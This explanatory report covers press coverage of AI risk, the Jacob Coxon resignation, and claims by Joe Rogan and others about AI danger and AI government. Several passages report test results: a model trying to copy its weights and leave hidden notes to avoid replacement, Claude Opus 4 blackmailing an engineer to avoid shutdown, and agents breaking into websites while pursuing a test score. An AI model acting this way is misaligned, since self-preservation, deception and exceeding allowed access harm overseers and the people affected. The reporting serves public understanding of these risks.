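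OpenAI's model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. It then summarised each harmful effect in a sentence and put it into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o found 36,793 harmful effects in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those downloaded.

The sorting into categories was fairly reliable, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 effects that the researchers had sorted themselves. The first step was weaker, with an F1 of 0.82. The researchers found an effect of AI in 77% of a random sample of 300 articles, while GPT-4o found one in 67% of the whole collection. That 10-point gap is larger than the sample's margin of error of about 5 points, so the model probably missed articles that a person would have included.

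The table shows how many of each country's articles about harm mentioned each of four types of risk. Allaham and colleagues give figures for all six countries for only these four. An article can mention more than one type.

| Type of risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
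| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

Coverage differed significantly between countries in every category except privacy and security. The researchers checked this with a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles observed in each group with the number expected if a risk were equally common everywhere, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected. For economic, social and environmental harm, the total was 54.76. Chance alone would produce a total above about 20.5 only once in a thousand times.

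But with thousands of articles, even a small gap can pass such a test. The 1.1-point gap between Britain and the United States on misinformation hardly matters, while the gap of nearly 20 points between South Africa and Israel on economic harm needs an explanation. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South African coverage may reflect the importance of social justice in the country's politics, but they say they lack the local expertise to be sure.

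Coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. The researchers sorted 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones, while discrimination appeared in 36.1% and 24.9% respectively. Both sides covered these subjects more than outlets near the centre did, but they meant different things by them. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots that favoured left-wing newspapers and about Google's Gemini model depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against Black applicants and other applicants of colour, and about police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a face-recognition error.

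Moderately right-wing outlets covered economic harm most (40.2%) and firmly right-wing ones least (25.7%), so coverage did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The firmly right-wing group contributed only about 460 articles, so a few prolific sites could strongly affect its figures.

When covering system safety, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction or loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards. Allaham and colleagues base this contrast on examples rather than a count. It fits polling from 2023, when Trump's voters were more worried. By October 2026 the polling had reversed, and right-wing coverage may have changed as well.

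### How much of it was about extinction?

The study has no separate category for extinction. The closest category covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which includes loss of control and dangerous abilities as well as ordinary malfunctions. It appeared in 20.0% of American articles about harm and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the two highest shares.

These percentages cover only articles that reported harm. If about 40% of American articles on AI did so, as in the whole sample, system safety appeared in about 8% of all American articles on AI. Stories about loss of control were only part of that 8%. Some stories about extinction would have been counted as misuse instead, such as those about a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help.

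Jobs have no category of their own either, but share one with inequality, cultural damage and environmental harm. That category came first in the United States. Misuse came second, followed by discrimination, system safety and misinformation at about a fifth each. Privacy and security received less attention, and over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency came last, at 9.3% of articles across the six countries. Yet in the October 2026 ABC poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would become unable to make their own decisions without AI. Unless coverage changed greatly after 2024, the number of news stories probably doesn't explain that worry. It may come from using the tools, or from watching children use them.

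Studies from before ChatGPT describe more positive coverage of AI. Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined thirty years of *The New York Times* and found more optimism than pessimism about AI throughout, although worry about losing control of it had grown. *An industry-led debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found that American newspapers mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks.

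Those findings are not a good guide to the press today. In the 2022–2024 sample, about 59% of the articles that described any effect of AI described at least one harmful effect. Harm was clearly a routine part of the coverage by then, but that does not make most of the coverage hostile, since one article can report both a benefit and a harm. The older studies measured tone or topic instead, so their results are not directly comparable with this figure.

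Changes since 2023 are harder to measure. Allaham and colleagues give combined figures for the whole period, which cannot show whether the extinction statement of May 2023 had a lasting effect on coverage. Their sample also ends 21 months before the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control must have received more coverage in the summer of 2026, when reporters had a case to write about. It would take a new count to show whether that coverage grew faster than coverage of jobs or data centres, which were also in the news far more than before.

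Researchers have studied public attitudes to AI more than news coverage of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 3.2%, or about eight studies, analysed news. The review searched for work on perception and trust, so it will have missed some studies of news coverage. More than a quarter of the studies covered the United States, and 8.4% covered China. The reviewers were surprised that hardly any of the empirical work dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

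### One resignation, many stories

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In his most widely repeated sentence, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

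Coxon was describing what other people believed could happen, not predicting that it would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In that reply, he gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade and said that current models were not an extinction threat, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

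The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies reports to other outlets, was the most restrained. AP's text appears in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), whose headline mentions neither death nor extinction. According to the article, Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, but he had written about AI's builders in general and about everyone dying. AP's phrase could also describe the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, so a reader could easily take it to mean a much smaller danger.

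AP gave useful context by explaining that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products look all-powerful, and by reporting Coxon's denial that his was a marketing stunt. It also mentioned the summer's break-ins and both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. But it gave no probability, and it described Hubinger and a colleague only as two employees who agreed. AP also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets, including Mint in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, reported views rather than people, and one person can account for several views.

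Broadcasters put the threat to life in their headlines. In the CBS News headline *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), the words "could grow" at least place the danger in the future. The story's online summary is less restrained, quoting Coxon as saying that AI's development doesn't look very different from *Terminator*, the film series about machines that try to exterminate humanity.

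The British radio station LBC ran a headline about AI wiping out the human race. The article, *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), explained that Coxon was reporting what people in the industry believed, and connected his warning to the escapes by OpenAI's agents. But it misquoted another of his claims. Coxon had written that "many" at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. LBC quoted him as saying that the company "has not internalised" it, which turns a criticism of many employees into a criticism of all of them.

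Partisan sites used the story to support arguments they were already making. *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), from the left-leaning site Raw Story, reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could kill everyone on Earth before the end of the decade. Hubinger was apparently one of them, but his public estimate was for the next ten years, to 2036. Raw Story thus attributed Coxon's earlier deadline to him.

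A columnist on the right-wing site RedState (2026) said that Coxon had "launched a new panic" and compared the alarm with what the column called hysteria over climate change and Covid. The columnist repeated social media users' suspicions of an organised publicity campaign and treated Hillary Clinton's support for controls on AI as a reason to distrust the warning, though who supports a claim is poor evidence of whether it is true. The columnist mainly objected to government regulation, but described the stakes as higher than ever and accepted that science-fiction nightmares might come true if AI went unchecked.

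The tabloid RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) had the most lurid presentation, but it reprinted much of what Coxon wrote, including his view that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and his belief that Anthropic's staff felt trapped in a race. For the opposing view, RadarOnline quoted anonymous users of X. One asked how software without a body could kill anyone, a reasonable question that an expert could have answered.

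*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), from the celebrity news site TMZ, led with the reassurance that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". It covered Coxon's CNN interview with Anderson Cooper, in which he said there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models were not intelligent enough to outwit people to that degree. RedState quoted the same interview for his view that future systems could cause "extreme havoc". Both quotations are consistent with what he believes, but read alone, they give very different impressions of how urgent he thought the danger was.

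Some reports differ because reporters who published on the first day had little except the posts. According to Mint, Coxon later told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. This narrows his original charge that neither company was acting responsibly, but people who read only the first reports would not know it. He also told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* added that he still held shares in OpenAI, which is relevant to judging his motives.

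### What could reporters have checked?

Coxon had claimed that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone by 2030. Reporters can't establish whether AI will do this, but they can more easily investigate whether its builders think it could. The full headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presents the extinction claim as Coxon's own. The article also says that Anthropic wants to be first to build an "uncontrollable" system, but Coxon had accused the company of taking a reckless gamble, not of wanting to lose control.

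Hubinger's reply confirms that at least one senior researcher considers extinction possible, but does not confirm the date. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030. This is a rough guide, because he gave 10% as a minimum and may not think the risk is constant. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad.

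Both men work at a company that has always presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, so they are not a fair sample of the people building AI. Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff suggests the belief is less common there. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, with no deadline. Coxon's "could" therefore has good support among researchers, but "by the end of the decade" has much less.

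### Does the press exaggerate the danger or neglect it?

Coverage of Coxon illustrates the charge of exaggeration. Headline writers omitted that he was reporting other people's belief, and Raw Story attributed an earlier deadline to a researcher than the researcher had given. An older complaint is that alarm about all-powerful machines distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, made this complaint and also argued that such alarm encouraged countries to compete.

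The count by Allaham and colleagues is fairly good evidence against the second complaint, at least up to October 2024. Extinction had not crowded out the other dangers. Economic harm and misuse received much more coverage than system safety, and discrimination received about as much American coverage as all kinds of system failure combined. However, a count of articles doesn't measure attention. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, and a thousand local reports on biased mortgage software might not reach as many people.

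Critics on the other side say journalists spent years treating extinction as science fiction. They can cite the pre-ChatGPT studies, in which business news and benefits dominated coverage, and AP's phrase "threaten human life" as evidence that some of the caution survived into 2026. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, even a reporter who quotes them accurately will understate their fear.

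The defence of the older coverage is that reporters wrote about what existed. In 2018 no AI system could plan and carry out a break-in, and newspapers did report the warnings from Hawking and Musk. That defence became much weaker in May 2023, when the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Their signatures are also evidence against the idea that executives admit their fear only in private, although they committed themselves to much less by signing one sentence than what Coxon says he heard.

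The complaints of exaggeration and neglect both have more merit than their opponents usually admit, because they apply to different parts of the news. Exaggeration is most obvious in headlines, where editors cut words such as "believe" first. Neglect in 2026 takes the form of vague language, which keeps a careful outlet from looking hysterical but leaves readers unsure what anyone fears. Reporters could avoid both by stating who holds the belief, how likely they think the outcome is and by when. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*, from a site that mainly covers Black entertainment and culture, did most of this under a sensational headline. It gave Hubinger's figure and the period it covered, then explained in two short sentences that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's forecast.

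## What do Joe Rogan and other well-known commentators say about AI danger?

Joe Rogan has discussed AI as a threat to humanity since at least 2024. In November 2026 he said that people will stop being the planet's top predator within 5 to 10 years. His tone varies a lot with his guest, and he often gets the details of the evidence wrong. Many other public figures now warn about AI, including politicians and broadcasters who agree on little else. Most of the best-known people offering reassurance invest in AI or build it.

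### Rogan's warnings from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Rogan interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises governments on AI risk. The US State Department had paid Gladstone for a report, published that March, which said advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction. It proposed a legal limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model. The brothers also told Rogan about "rant mode", in which GPT-4, when asked to repeat one word over and over, would stop and write about its own suffering.

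At least some of this may be text that ChatGPT memorised in training. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that the same trick could make it reproduce such passages. Its training text includes a lot of writing about unhappy people and a fair amount of fiction about unhappy robots.

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Rogan in June as "astonished and appalled" by this. Its writer was surprised that he did not connect the ban with investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had come on the show after the 2024 election to celebrate Trump's victory and criticise President Biden's approach to AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

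A few days later Rogan told the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that the danger "must be confronted" before it was too late, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running*. By late 2025 he was also imagining AI as a saviour. On Jesse Michels's podcast *American Alchemy*, he suggested that Jesus might return as an artificial intelligence, reasoning that nothing is more virgin than a computer. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but his later proposal that AI should govern is also based on the idea that a superior mind might rescue people rather than replace them.

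AI now comes up on Rogan's podcast even when the guest has no connection to it. In February 2026 Rogan talked to Evan Hafer, a former soldier who founded a coffee company. The editor's notes to The Singju Post's *Joe Rogan Podcast 2453 w Evan Hafer Transcript* (2026) list the topics as coffee roasting, archery and the risks of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI, a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

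Rogan was much more alarmed after the summer's break-ins. "I think we're in trouble," he told the comedian Sam Morril in an episode released on 29 September, as indy100 reported. In the same week OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had breached an Australian government website. Rogan argued that people feel the trouble is manageable because AI systems have so far only broken into websites, and he asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. It is reasonable to warn against judging a growing danger by the damage so far, and Amodei had made a similar point in his essay two weeks earlier.

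Rogan also compared the situation to *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, all "on steroids". In *1984* a human government uses technology to watch and control its citizens, while in the two films the machines have escaped human control. Someone who fears the first danger would want to limit what governments can do with AI, but someone who fears the second might want governments to have more power over it.

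Rogan made his most extreme statements in November, in an episode with the comedian Sam Tallent. This account comes from Lebanon24's *تحذير جديد يتعلّق بالذكاء الإصطناعيّ*, an Arabic report that credits the Russian state broadcaster RT, so his exact words may differ. Rogan said that AI was digital life rather than a technology, that it would become infinitely more intelligent than people, and that something would then have absolute control over them. He thought it was already too late to stop AI from taking over society. One of the few benefits he foresaw was that people might unite after a widespread social collapse.

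He also told Tallent that a foreign country in control of a true superintelligence could disable America's infrastructure. This does not fit well with the rest of what he said, because no country would control a superintelligence that had absolute control over humanity. Yampolskiy had made this point to him sixteen months before, saying that it would not matter whether Chinese, Russians or Americans built a system that nobody could control.

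Yet Rogan was fairly calm in another episode reported that month, with Bob Gymlan, who makes videos about Bigfoot and other mysteries. RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Sounds Alarm Over Major 'Worldwide' Tech Outages* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "digital life form" was "rattling at the crib". But he also said that he was nervous but not scared, and that "we're going to be okay". He compared the present to earlier upheavals that frightened people and then passed. Rogan has become more alarmed since 2024, but he doesn't seem to have a settled estimate of how likely disaster is.

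### Yampolskiy and Andreessen

Rogan considers people's financial interests when deciding whom to believe about AI. In July 2025 he told Yampolskiy that he hears two very different answers about AI depending on how much money people have in it, and that those with AI companies expect it to benefit humanity. His conversations with Yampolskiy and Andreessen seem to fit this pattern well. Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody can control superintelligence. Andreessen invests in AI and runs one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms.

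Yampolskiy immediately told him that the rule was wrong, according to Speak's transcript of the episode, *#2345*. He said the heads of the AI laboratories were all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us". This goes too far in the other direction. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but calling something a threat is different from predicting that it will happen.

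Rogan said Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of doom was 99.9%. Yampolskiy explained that this was another way of saying that it is impossible to control superintelligence indefinitely. Unlike Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, Yampolskiy's figure has no deadline and rests on an argument instead of a forecast.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that complex software has no faults. Faults in ordinary software are tolerable because the harm can often be repaired, as when a bank replaces a stolen credit card. But a superintelligence could kill everyone, which would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Yampolskiy said that a system that makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong would doom humanity within ten minutes.

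On those numbers, the system would make ten mistakes in ten minutes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%. But he assumes that any mistake is fatal. If only one in a million were, the system would make about 0.53 fatal mistakes a year on average, which gives a 41% chance of catastrophe in the first year and more than 99% within ten years. So the argument still holds without that assumption, at least with these invented numbers.

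The argument is weaker on whether safety can improve. If engineers halved the rate of fatal mistakes every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 35%. Catastrophe is certain only if the risk stays above some minimum forever. Yampolskiy thinks it will, because each superintelligence would build a more capable successor and the safety mechanism would have to work on all of them. He may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the arithmetic.

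Yampolskiy also said that nobody had published a refutation, and he challenged other researchers to prove that the problem can be solved. The lack of such a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no procedure can check every program for a property such as safety. But engineers can prove that some programs are safe if they design them to be checked. Developers don't design today's AI models that way, which is the stronger part of his argument.

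Rogan did challenge Yampolskiy on some of this, saying that Andreessen and many others regarded such warnings as "fear mongering" and asking how AI could destroy humanity. Yampolskiy mentioned hacked nuclear facilities and synthetic biology, then said that a superintelligence would find a new method that he was not clever enough to predict. He added that people could no more control it than squirrels could control people. Rogan accepted that. The answer is consistent, but it gives a sceptic nothing specific to examine.

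He also did not correct Yampolskiy's mistaken claim that surveys of machine learning experts put the chance of doom at 30%. In the largest such survey, by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Andreessen's episode came out on 19 May 2026. TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) reports that he said artificial general intelligence had already arrived with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which he claimed outperform top human experts in many fields. His firm republished the conversation as *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), with a summary saying that he expects AI's long-term effects to be "overwhelmingly positive". He thinks AI adds to people's abilities more than it replaces people, and that it lets one person do what used to take a team of experts.

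Rogan's guests Andreessen and Yampolskiy agree that the machines are powerful but disagree about whether people will stay in charge of them. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that AI will not want to kill anyone because it isn't alive and has no goals. He described it as code that people write, own and control. Rogan's talk of digital life contradicts this. Yampolskiy thinks it doesn't matter whether AI is alive or conscious. When Rogan brought up sentience, Yampolskiy replied that safety researchers care about what a system can do, regardless of whether it feels anything. A chess program wins without wanting anything in the human sense, and OpenAI's agents did not need to be alive to break into Hugging Face.

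According to the summary from Andreessen's firm, he and Rogan discussed fears of mass unemployment, surveillance, censorship and centralised power. The summary does not list loss of control or extinction, which took up most of Yampolskiy's opening minutes. This is only weak evidence that Rogan left them out, because the firm may have omitted topics that were awkward for its founder. But the choice of guest did change which dangers Rogan and his guests discussed.

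Critics on the left attacked Andreessen over jobs. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that in April he had called stories about job losses from AI "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. In the week of his appearance, Meta cut 8,000 jobs and the software company Intuit cut about 17% of its workforce, while both put more staff or money into AI. Those cuts make "all fake" hard to defend, but they do not disprove his prediction, since new jobs could appear later and in other companies.

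### How accurate are the claims Rogan repeats?

**AI has tried to copy itself to avoid replacement.** Rogan told Yampolskiy that ChatGPT-4, on learning that a new version would replace it, had uploaded itself to other servers and left messages for its future self. He seems to have combined two real tests of other models. In the first, which OpenAI reported in December 2024, the outside evaluator Apollo Research let the o1 model find memos about a plan to replace it with a model that had different goals. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The testers had planted fake files, so no real weights were copied.

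The messages come from Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Apollo had found that an early version tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, and Anthropic trained the model further before release. Yampolskiy did not correct the mix-up and said only that researchers had predicted such behaviour decades ago.

Rogan told Tallent that whistleblowers had warned him that AI could deceive and even blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had itself published evidence of this behavior. In an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in 84% of trials it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The result shows that the model could choose blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

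**The claim that engineers believe Claude is sentient** doesn't match Anthropic's position, which is that it doesn't know. The constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave, calls the model's moral status deeply uncertain. Kyle Fish, whom the company hired to study the welfare of AI systems, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he saw about a 15% chance that Claude or another current model was conscious, which means he thought it probably wasn't. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, did publicly say in 2022 that he believed a chatbot was sentient, but he was talking about a different model, and Google fired him.

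The claim that **one GPT model made the next** probably comes from OpenAI's February 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, which called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said its staff had used early versions to find errors in the training process, manage the model's release and analyse test results. People still decided what to build and directed the work. Even so, this claim is the closest of the three to the truth. Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement is about the same trend, and AI systems have taken over more of this work since February.

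Rogan tends to start from something real but leave out qualifying details, such as that a file was planted, a percentage was low or a human was supervising. Later events have sometimes resembled what he described. A year after he talked about a model that left messages and moved between servers, OpenAI's agents left files for one another and broke into another company's machines, although they were pursuing a test score rather than trying to survive.

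His evidence was weaker in November 2026. With Gymlan, he listed failures at airlines, banks, Microsoft and the National Security Agency (NSA) as evidence of something "they're not totally in control of". RadarOnline pointed out that Microsoft blamed a software bug that had overloaded its servers. The transport secretary said a badly installed router had grounded the flights. The NSA reported a fault during routine maintenance, and nobody had publicly confirmed a cyberattack.

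### Other podcasts

Several large podcasts have hosted the same few guests. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose long interviews resemble Rogan's, has also interviewed both Yampolskiy and Andreessen. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy distinguishes three risks: that everyone dies, that everyone suffers so badly that they wish they were dead, and that people survive but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. Many people have similar fears about jobs, but this loss of purpose would remain even if governments replaced everyone's income.

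In June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton gave a less absolute warning on *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular British podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. On the podcast, he advised people worried about jobs to train as plumbers. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, though he calls such estimates gut feeling. He thinks survival is more likely than not, so a listener who heard only Yampolskiy would wrongly think that the leading experts consider doom certain.

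Yampolskiy has not softened his position. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast mainly about energy and ecology, that a pause was not enough and that people should never build general superintelligence. He called the idea of controlling it a "perpetual safety machine", a reference to the perpetual motion machines that physics rules out. He also said he likes technology, and his proposed ban would cover only general superintelligence.

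### Celebrities and politicians who warn

An unlikely group signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Hinton also signed.

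They could all sign it partly because the text, a call for a conditional ban, is so short. An introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom, national security and extinction, so each signatory could have a different danger in mind. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity rather than replace it and that there would be no second chance. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, harms children and makes money from advertising, all of which is possible without superintelligence.

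The statement's proposal is weaker than Yampolskiy's, because scientists and the public could end the ban. But if he is right that control is impossible, scientists should never agree to end it, and the two proposals would have the same effect.

Beck had warned for years that artificial general intelligence would upend society by 2030, according to TheBlaze. In 2026, after hearing Andreessen, an AI optimist, tell Rogan that it was already here, Beck accepted the claim and warned that AI was arriving too fast for people to adapt. He called the benefits "staggering" and gave the example of a single mother who gets free tutoring and legal explanations. He most fears that people who never learned to question information will follow AI blindly. Most respondents in the ABC poll had a similar worry.

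Bannon is harsher. His daily programme, *War Room*, employs a correspondent, Joe Allen, who specialises in transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind. The show presents AI as a project by a few rich men to replace human beings as God or nature made them. Bannon has complained that opening a nail salon involves more regulation than developing AI.

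Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has focused on who will profit from AI. In October 2025 his staff on a Senate committee reported that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They used ChatGPT to estimate which jobs were at risk, so the figure deserves little confidence. In December he called for a halt to building new data centres. Sanders has also warned that AI could escape human control, but he usually lists this danger after job losses and the power of billionaires.

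### Reassurance, and blame for the companies

Andreessen repeated his case in June 2026 in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, a podcast episode hosted by the writer Michael Malice (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). According to the episode's summary, he said that many common fears come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. This is a good answer to people who expect machines to take their jobs, since earlier machines created new occupations. It does not address Yampolskiy's fear, because no earlier machine could plan or resist correction.

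Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, considers talk of an existential threat nonsense because he thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence requires. If he is right, companies will need new methods before they can build superintelligence, which would give people more time. But systems that fall well short of his standard for real intelligence can still do serious damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

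Other critics accept neither the warnings about superintelligence nor the industry's promises. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that both exaggerate what the products can do. In their view, the harm comes from companies that use AI as an excuse to cut jobs, watch people and make public services worse. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), compared the AI companies to colonial empires because they take other people's data, labour and natural resources.

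Rogan shares some of this distrust. He told Yampolskiy that interviewing Altman in 2023 had been like talking to a politician during a presidential campaign, whose every answer had gone through a focus group, though he also called Altman a "very nice guy". Unlike Bender and Hanna, he distrusts Altman because he believes the technology works. He said Altman would go on creating a "monster that is going to destroy the human race" without admitting it. Yampolskiy objected that the laboratories were running an experiment on eight billion people, and that nobody could consent to it because nobody understood what they would be agreeing to.

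### Where left and right agree

Bannon and Sanders both opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and both say that a handful of technology billionaires are deciding the future of ordinary workers without asking them. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban suggests that politicians of both parties saw little to gain from defending the industry on this point, though some Republican senators objected mainly because it would have overridden their own states' laws.

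Their reasons differ. Sanders sees AI as the latest way for owners to take a larger share of what workers produce. On Rogan's show in June 2025, he argued that if AI makes people more productive, they should get a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. A fairer division of the gains would address much of his complaint. It would do much less to satisfy Bannon and his audience, who object to machines taking over human roles and to what they regard as an attack on human nature.

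Bannon and Sanders also disagree about China. Bannon regards it as an enemy and wants the United States to stop selling it advanced chips, while Sanders has called for international cooperation on AI that includes China. So the two can work together to stop a law that protects AI companies, but would have difficulty agreeing on an AI law of their own.

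## Why does Joe Rogan say AI should take over government?

Joe Rogan likes the idea of AI government, in which an AI system would make binding political decisions instead of elected or appointed people. He thinks politicians are greedy, vain and too quick to start wars, and that a machine would have none of those faults. In October 2024 he introduced the idea as something he feared. By March 2026, four weeks into the American war with Iran, he said, at least partly as a joke, that he couldn't wait for it, and in September he called it his "crazy hope". Plenty of evidence supports his complaint about politicians, but it is a poor reason to give power to a ruler nobody can vote out.

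### From a fear to a "crazy hope"

Rogan described his AI government in an episode with Francis Foster and Konstantin Kisin, who host the British podcast *Triggernometry*. TheTVDB's *#2220* (2024) gives the release date as 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election. They had been talking about AI taking the jobs of drivers, programmers and accountants, and Rogan said his fear was that people would start asking why they don't use AI for government. But the government he goes on to describe in Speak AI's transcript, *#2220*, hardly sounds frightening. It would have no greed, lust, ego or need for power, and it would never post that it hated Taylor Swift, as Trump had done that September.

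Rogan said AI would also share out natural resources equally, and asked why companies should control oil when "the ground belongs to the humans". A guest replied that this would work until the system went rogue and noticed how much damage people do to the planet. (The transcript only numbers the speakers, but this was almost certainly Foster, since the other guest mentions his own Russian name.) Rogan agreed that this was "the problem with being objective". The three then joked about a machine that tells people to bring robbery, rape and murder down to zero or die.

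Rogan's next remark on the subject came in September 2025, when he told the actor Matthew McConaughey that "real AI" would probably be our governor and our president. According to the transcript, Speak AI's *#2379*, they had just agreed that hardly anyone expects to live to see a world without war. Rogan had then said that governments could use technology to control people, for example through social credit scores. He predicted that people would point to Trump's tweets and the Biden family's scandals and conclude that AI should run everything, but he didn't say that he wanted this to happen.

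The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Rogan had supported Trump in 2024 partly because Trump promised no new wars, and in March Rogan said that many voters felt betrayed. He also worried about Trump's age, saying on 11 March that the president was about to turn 80 and "doesn't have much to lose", according to Inquisitr's *Joe Rogan Says Trump 'Doesn't Have Much to Lose'* (2026).

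Rogan's most enthusiastic remarks came on 26 March, in an episode with the comedian and political commentator Dave Smith. They were using Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look up allegations about a firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run. The firm had reportedly explored buying rights to tariff refunds, which would pay off only if the courts struck down Trump's tariffs. "God, I love AI," Rogan said, and then, "I can't wait until it takes over government." He added that AI wouldn't be greedy. Smith wasn't sure AI could do much worse than people, "as long as it determines that human life is valuable".

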